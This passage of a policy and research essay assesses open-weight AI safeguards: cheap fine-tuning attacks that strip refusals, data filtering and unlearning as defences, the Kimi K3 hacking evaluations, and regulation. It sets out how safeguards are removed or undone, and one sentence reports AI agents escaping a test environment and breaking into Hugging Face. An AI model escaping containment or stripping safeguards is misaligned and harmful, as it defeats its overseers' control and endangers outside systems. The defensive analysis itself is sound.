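Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at time and cost. They estimate that an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of updates. They are unsure whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

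Sharing lowers the cost per user further. If a skilled group spends $10,000 removing a safeguard and 10,000 people download the result, that works out to a dollar each. A safeguard on a publicly released model should therefore be judged by how much it would cost the most capable person willing to publish a stripped copy to remove it, rather than a typical user. A safeguard that stops most hobbyists could still delay that copy, or make it worse than the original.

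An attacker may need expertise and suitable training data as well as computing power. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. It is probably a small obstacle to removing refusals, because earlier attacks succeeded with a handful of examples, harmless text or a single prompt. Data should be harder to find if the attacker has to add knowledge that the model lacks. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open-weight models will probably require defences that eliminate the harmful knowledge itself.

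## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of the model instead?

A safety-trained model can often produce the harmful answers it refuses to give. If a model never learned the material, removing its refusals makes it comply but doesn't enable it to answer correctly. Refusals therefore reduce the product of compliance and accuracy by lowering compliance, while missing knowledge reduces it by lowering accuracy.

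Ignorance also takes more information to undo than refusal does. An attacker can use a hundred examples to train a model to comply, but that is too few to cover a whole field's facts. The attacker has to supply those facts through further training or in the prompt. To keep a model ignorant, developers use pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous topic before training starts.

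### A model that never read about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from texts on threat-related biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage passed the rest to a small classifier, which judged whether each one was about the topic or only shared some of its vocabulary. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

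The "strong" filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of pretraining. The "weak" filter used the classifier only on that smaller set, and kept nearly half of the documents flagged there.

The unfiltered model answered just over half the questions correctly on a public multiple-choice test of threat-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so this result is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. The team therefore made two harder versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. On the first version, filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but some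 safeguards added after training lowered the score further. On the second, filtered models scored at chance level. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the missing material by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, in 10,000 updates. They estimated that filtering resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added to finished models. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its internal states for harmful text.

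Teaching the models false biology worked less well. The researchers rewrote the documents to include errors and mixed them into the last part of pretraining, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### What the missing knowledge costs an attacker

Those 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred updates could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. The documents in their attack came from a research project that deliberately chose fairly harmless material, and whose datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Assembling dangerous material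 would probably take rarer expertise, though nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

A later experiment suggests that filtering is much easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training data most related to it. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with one billion weights, this took only about 100,000 tokens.

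The two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts. This probably explains much of the gap, but the models and filters differed too. The 300 million token figure comes from one set of models and one test, so developers can't assume that every filtered model would withstand that much training.

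### Filtering or unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. A common method, called RMU, trains the model's internal state $h$ towards a fixed random vector $v$ on unwanted text $x_f$, and keeps it close to its original value $h_0$ on other text $x_r$. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f) - v \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

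where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Che and colleagues had already shown that a few updates can undo this kind of training.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared an unlearning method, RMU, with two kinds of filtering, also using medicine as the stand-in. Document filtering drops whole texts. Token filtering hides only the medical words and passages, so an article on hydroponic farming could lose its sentence about food poisoning and keep the rest. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo the strictest token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering. Before the attack, the RMU model had shown much less medical knowledge than the filtered ones, so a test at that stage would have favoured the safeguard that was easiest to undo.

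Glarou and Jaggi added a third approach, which suppresses the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that raised the loss on the medical documents they had filtered out:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ is the strength of the suppression. The table gives their results for models with one billion weights. The middle columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to test questions relative to an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model contains less knowledge.

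| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, up from three times in the smallest model the researchers trained. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

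Unlearning still has one practical advantage because a developer can apply it to a finished model. A mistake in a filter may not show up until the end of a long training run, and Casper and colleagues note that fixing it can mean training the model again. A 2025 method by Lee and others combines the two approaches by training a new model to imitate an unlearned one, but they tested it only on models with up to 500 million weights.

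### Does it work in larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering had more effect on the larger ones. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model using about a thirtieth of the computing if they had filtered out whole documents, and less than a 7,000th if they had used the strictest token filtering.

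*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for virology in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The paper's explanation is that as models grow, more of what an unfiltered model learns about a subject comes from specialised texts, which a filtered model never sees. The study's larger filtered models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning better. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining.

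None of these 2026 experiments used a language model as large as O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight ones, and leading open-weight models are far larger. The trend could reverse at that scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. In Rathi and Radford's tests, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

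Results for specialised biological models are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining models of several sizes on protein data with different amounts of filtering, then measuring what it takes to recover the lost ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering such models is effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

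### What developers have filtered

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data to remove hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), these were automatic classifiers for several kinds of harmful content, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. OpenAI also roughly halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets.

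The halving had little visible effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest, as a consolation, that an attacker may not gain much by putting the missing biology text back.

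Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering failed, and say that filtering's success may depend on how a developer does it. But the comparison mainly tests the halving, which is much weaker than removing a subject. If a developer drops half of all documents at random, a fact in two documents disappears a quarter of the time, and a fact in ten disappears about one time in a thousand. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence of how well a thorough filter works. The researchers also say that restoring the filtered hazardous documents might have made their attack stronger.

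Google reports filtering the training data for its open-weight Gemma models, but in less detail. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says Google removed personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked.

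Developers of biological models have been more specific. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

### Facts and dispositions

Filtering seems to work much better against technical knowledge than against bad behaviour. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. each removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien et al. tested variants of one of Maini's filtered models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

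O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. But being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training, because a model that learns ordinary helpfulness can also become willing to help with a crime.

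A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the strictest token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the ordinary ones, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach it different rules for different areas of medicine.

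Narrow scientific topics are also hard to filter out, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that the surrounding science stays in the training data. Models can sometimes infer a fact that no single document states, and filling a small gap in a well-known field should take little text.

### What a filter can't keep out

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts this way, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

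A search tool could supply such text automatically. The researchers reply that the model then adds little, since people could search for themselves. That holds for simple facts, but someone who finds a technical paper may still need help to understand and apply it.

Filtering also removes useful knowledge. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's results damaged the model's knowledge of biology, which they wanted to keep, much more than its knowledge of other subjects. Casper and colleagues add that O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents. A developer can reduce these losses with a more precise filter, but not when the same knowledge is both dangerous and useful.

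Filtering is difficult in cybersecurity mainly because the same explanation of a software flaw can help one reader exploit it and another repair it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skills without harming defensive ones. Much of a model's hacking ability may also come from material other than security texts. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. A model that overcomes these weaknesses through ordinary programming work would probably get better at hacking too, and filtering out hacking documents would not prevent that.

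## What do these attacks mean for the decision to release weights?

Before developers publish a model's weights, they usually test how often it refuses harmful requests. Shadow alignment and the weak-to-strong jailbreak suggest that these tests should count for little in the decision to publish. The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the trained refusals cheaply.
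2. The developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.
3. The filters and monitoring around a hosted model don't come with the download.

If all three are true, some people will have the model without safeguards for as long as they want it. The developer should therefore base the release decision on what the model can do without safeguards. The developer can still safely release a model that has no dangerous capabilities, even if it complies with every request.

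### How well the premises hold

US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, might resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But they added that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards on their own hardware, however well it resists prompts. The evidence that safeguards can be removed is weakest for the very largest models, which few outsiders can afford to retrain. A better defence could also prevent removal, although every model in TamperBench failed against some attack.

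Closed models can lose their safeguards too, through paid fine-tuning or distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers. An article in Tech Policy Press uses this to argue that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because someone might remove them. That seems right, since refusals still stop people who don't tamper with the model. But a refusal test still isn't good evidence of how a model will behave once its weights are published.

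Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. No developer could recall published weights this way. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), the same is true of leaked weights.

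The irreversibility of releasing weights matters most when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will contribute to one serious incident a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after two months, we expect 0.2 incidents. If the weights are public and stay useful for two years, we expect 2.4, twelve times as many, because the developer can't withdraw them.

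The premise about filters and monitoring is true of a private copy, but many users of open-weight models never make one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Users of the larger ones often rent access from a company that hosts the model and can add its own filters, but those filters don't cover people who run the model themselves.

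### What a release adds

Attackers already have other models, search engines and textbooks. In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open foundation models, Kapoor, Bommasani and others argued for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what these sources already make possible. They asked analysts to describe a specific threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, and the evidence that open models increase the risk. They found too little research for this analysis for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also considered marginal risk in a report that year, and advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them at that point.

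If $R(S)$ is the expected harm when people have access to a set $S$ of models and other tools, the marginal risk of a new model $m$ is

$$\Delta R(m) = R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S)$$

The answer depends heavily on what goes into $S$. Tse and colleagues compare a release with existing tools and proprietary models, and consider the added risk minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a closed model's safeguards may block access to some of its abilities. Suppose that attempts at some harmful task succeed 30% of the time with a closed model stripped of its safeguards, 10% with the service that customers can use, and 28% with a stripped open-weight model. The open-weight model seems to add nothing when compared with the stripped closed model, but it gives an attacker a success rate 18 percentage points higher than the closed service does. The comparison should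 therefore use closed models with their safeguards on.

Marginal risk has another weakness, which OpenAI's researchers raised in their study of gpt-oss: each release raises the baseline for the next. For a series of releases $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the individual risks add up to the whole increase:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta R(m_k) = R(S_n) - R(S_0)$$

If every developer accepts a limit of one unit of added risk per release, twenty releases can add twenty units without anyone exceeding the limit. If two companies hold equally dangerous models, the first to publish adds all the risk and the second adds none. Either company can justify publishing first by claiming that the other is about to publish.

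Defenders of the concept can reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is already public. That is true, but the sum shows that a limit on each release doesn't limit the total, so a policy also needs a ceiling on $R(S_n)$ or a baseline fixed at some past date. A fixed baseline seems unfair to the latest developer, who has to answer for risk that earlier ones created, but only unpublished models can still be withheld. The total can also fall over time, for example as software companies repair the flaws that a model can exploit.

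Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison at the time of release doesn't establish how much harm the model will eventually cause. Better reasoning can make misuse more practical, and further fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. They propose agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger a new evaluation. Once a model is published, though, a new evaluation can only warn defenders and inform the next release. Tse and colleagues also propose scaling scrutiny to a model's ability relative to the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed them. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones, almost none would receive that testing, even if their abilities become dangerous.

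Developers often cite marginal risk but seldom measure it. More than two years after the 2024 paper, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these baselines.

### What openness gives in return

Much of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues could calculate refusal directions, and Che and colleagues could compare model tampering to prompt-based attacks, only because they had the weights. If developers had released no weights, these weaknesses would probably still exist in closed models, and fewer people would know about them.

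Companies mostly want open weights for cost and control. The signatories of an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) want to keep control of their data, adapt models to their own needs and avoid dependence on one provider. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. Brookings adds that anyone can build a specialised product on an open-weight model, whereas the provider of a closed model will build only a few.

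The decision also affects who controls the technology. The June export order made Anthropic's models unavailable to every customer at once, including those who had done nothing wrong. Whoever can recall a dangerous model can also cut off a hospital or a newspaper. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay in favour of open weights, describes the disagreement as partly about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

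Companies on both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang campaigns for open weights, sells chips to people who run open models. These interests are a reason to rely more on measurements than on open letters, though they don't make either side wrong.

Defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse. To check that a repair works, a security team may have to write the attack it is meant to stop, and a hosted model may refuse to help. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.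 The attacking agents used closed models that OpenAI controlled, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the break-in.

This is good evidence that defenders need capable models with few refusals, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them. A developer that keeps its weights private can relax refusals for customers it has vetted. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a small organisation may find out during an attack that it doesn't qualify.

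### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model in between and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

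The institutes also gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack on the network has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, well below the best closed models but above GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

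One success in ten attempts gives a very imprecise estimate of the true rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try 22 times without consequence has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a route through it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

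Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests, so nobody had to remove them. For the American models, the institutes switched off the external safeguards that are on in the public versions. The results therefore come fairly close to comparing ability without safeguards, at least in hacking. They also show how the choice of baseline affects marginal risk. Kimi K3 added nothing new to what closed models could already do, but it was a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, which an attacker could already download and strip of its safeguards.

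Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from the browser test alone. The assessment didn't cover biology or the effect of further training. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. A licence can give the company grounds to sue someone who misuses the model, but it doesn't stop that person from running it.

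### How far open models trail

According to Hedlin, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI as finding a larger gap on some tests than on its narrow hacking tasks. Kimi K3's results fit this, since it scored a third of the points on the browser test but never completed the hardest step. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how these gaps look.

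An estimate like this measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. It predicts the future lag only if both keep improving at similar rates. If closed developers paused and open ones didn't, the lag would shrink. UK AISI concludes that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's leading hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

### What the law requires

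The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Whether or not the weights are open, providers of those models must test them (including with adversarial methods), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

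The Act constrains the person who removes the refusals much less. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. Shadow alignment took an hour on one processor, which even at $10^{15}$ calculations per second comes to $3.6 \times 10^{18}$, less than a two-millionth of the threshold. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the modified model, but the duty to assess risk in advance stays with the original developer.

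The United States relies on voluntary cooperation at the federal level. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify by their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not. The order rules out using the section on this framework to require a licence for publishing a model. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

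Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House framework for testing AI models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing. Its sources are unnamed people who attended the meeting or were familiar with it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report an exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The government finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Because the programme is voluntary, developers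 could have declined the tests anyway, so the exemption matters more as a sign of what a later, compulsory version might leave out.

The administration has since restated its support for open weights, according to a White House official quoted on 24 November in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The article also reports that the government is considering tougher action against Chinese models. Six American companies have signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and do little to address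 what strangers might do with a downloaded model.

Some states go further. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points to laws on frontier models in New York and California, and to a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing weights.

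Export controls have so far not restricted open-weight models. According to a Tech Policy Press article on the Anthropic order, published weights have avoided licensing because nobody can contain their distribution, and the government isn't currently enforcing the licensing rule for model weights anyway. Oddly, the government has found it easier to restrict the models that their developers can still control.

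### What each option could achieve

Testing a tampered copy is the cheapest precaution. A developer that has spent millions of dollars on training can afford to remove the model's refusals and measure what it can still do, then train it further in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did. Because open models lag behind closed ones, evaluators will usually have spent months with closed models of similar ability and will know what to look for. But testing helps only if someone acts on the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot's planned release, and the release went ahead.

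Staged access leaves more time to act. The developer hosts the model first, gives vetted researchers the means to alter it, and publishes the weights later if the results are good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It finds no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly. Kimi K3's hosted stage was planned to last at most eleven days. If every open-weight developer added a three-month stage, a lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten. If only one did, its customers could download a rival's model in the meantime. A hosted stage also shows how people misuse the service, but they may act differently with a private copy that nobody else can see.

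A developer that withholds weights above a capability threshold never has to recall them, as long as nobody steals them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to this position. He supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open weights. In a passage that SiliconANGLE quotes, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But one developer's decision to withhold weights doesn't bind the others. If three developers each have an 80% chance of withholding an equally dangerous model, and decide independently, the chance that all three withhold is about 51%.

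In practice, then, withholding weights mostly gives people time to prepare, and how much that helps depends on the danger. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months would let closed developers warn everyone and prepare. That argument concerns AI systems that might seize power, and it assumes that the closed systems are trustworthy. A few months could be enough to find and repair many software flaws, and the executive order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, but organisations that install repairs slowly would remain exposed. Biological threats are harder to prepare for, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than the current lag.

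Governments could also put duties on the companies that distribute and run open-weight models. The Tech Policy Press article on risk reviews argues that reviews will have no force without a ban on models that fail them, which requires a way to restrict access to dangerous open-weight models. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* likewise calls enforcement futile and recommends preparing for powerful models without guardrails.

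Both sides have a point, because the effect of imposing duties on hosts depends on the size of the model. Someone who wants to use one of the largest models usually has to rent the hardware. A cloud provider could check who they are, and a company that sells access to the model could filter requests. A download platform could refuse to list versions with the safeguards removed, which would at least make them harder for casual users to find. These measures would not stop someone running a small model on a laptop, a provider in another country or a group with its own hardware. Duties on hosts would therefore work best against unskilled users of very large models, and that protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

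Hedlin would prefer that the United States compete by making safer open-weight models a national priority, since most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. A safer model would have to stay safe after tampering. For now, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems a more promising way to achieve that than training better refusals. The model would also have to be good enough that people choose it, and an attacker could still download a less safe one.
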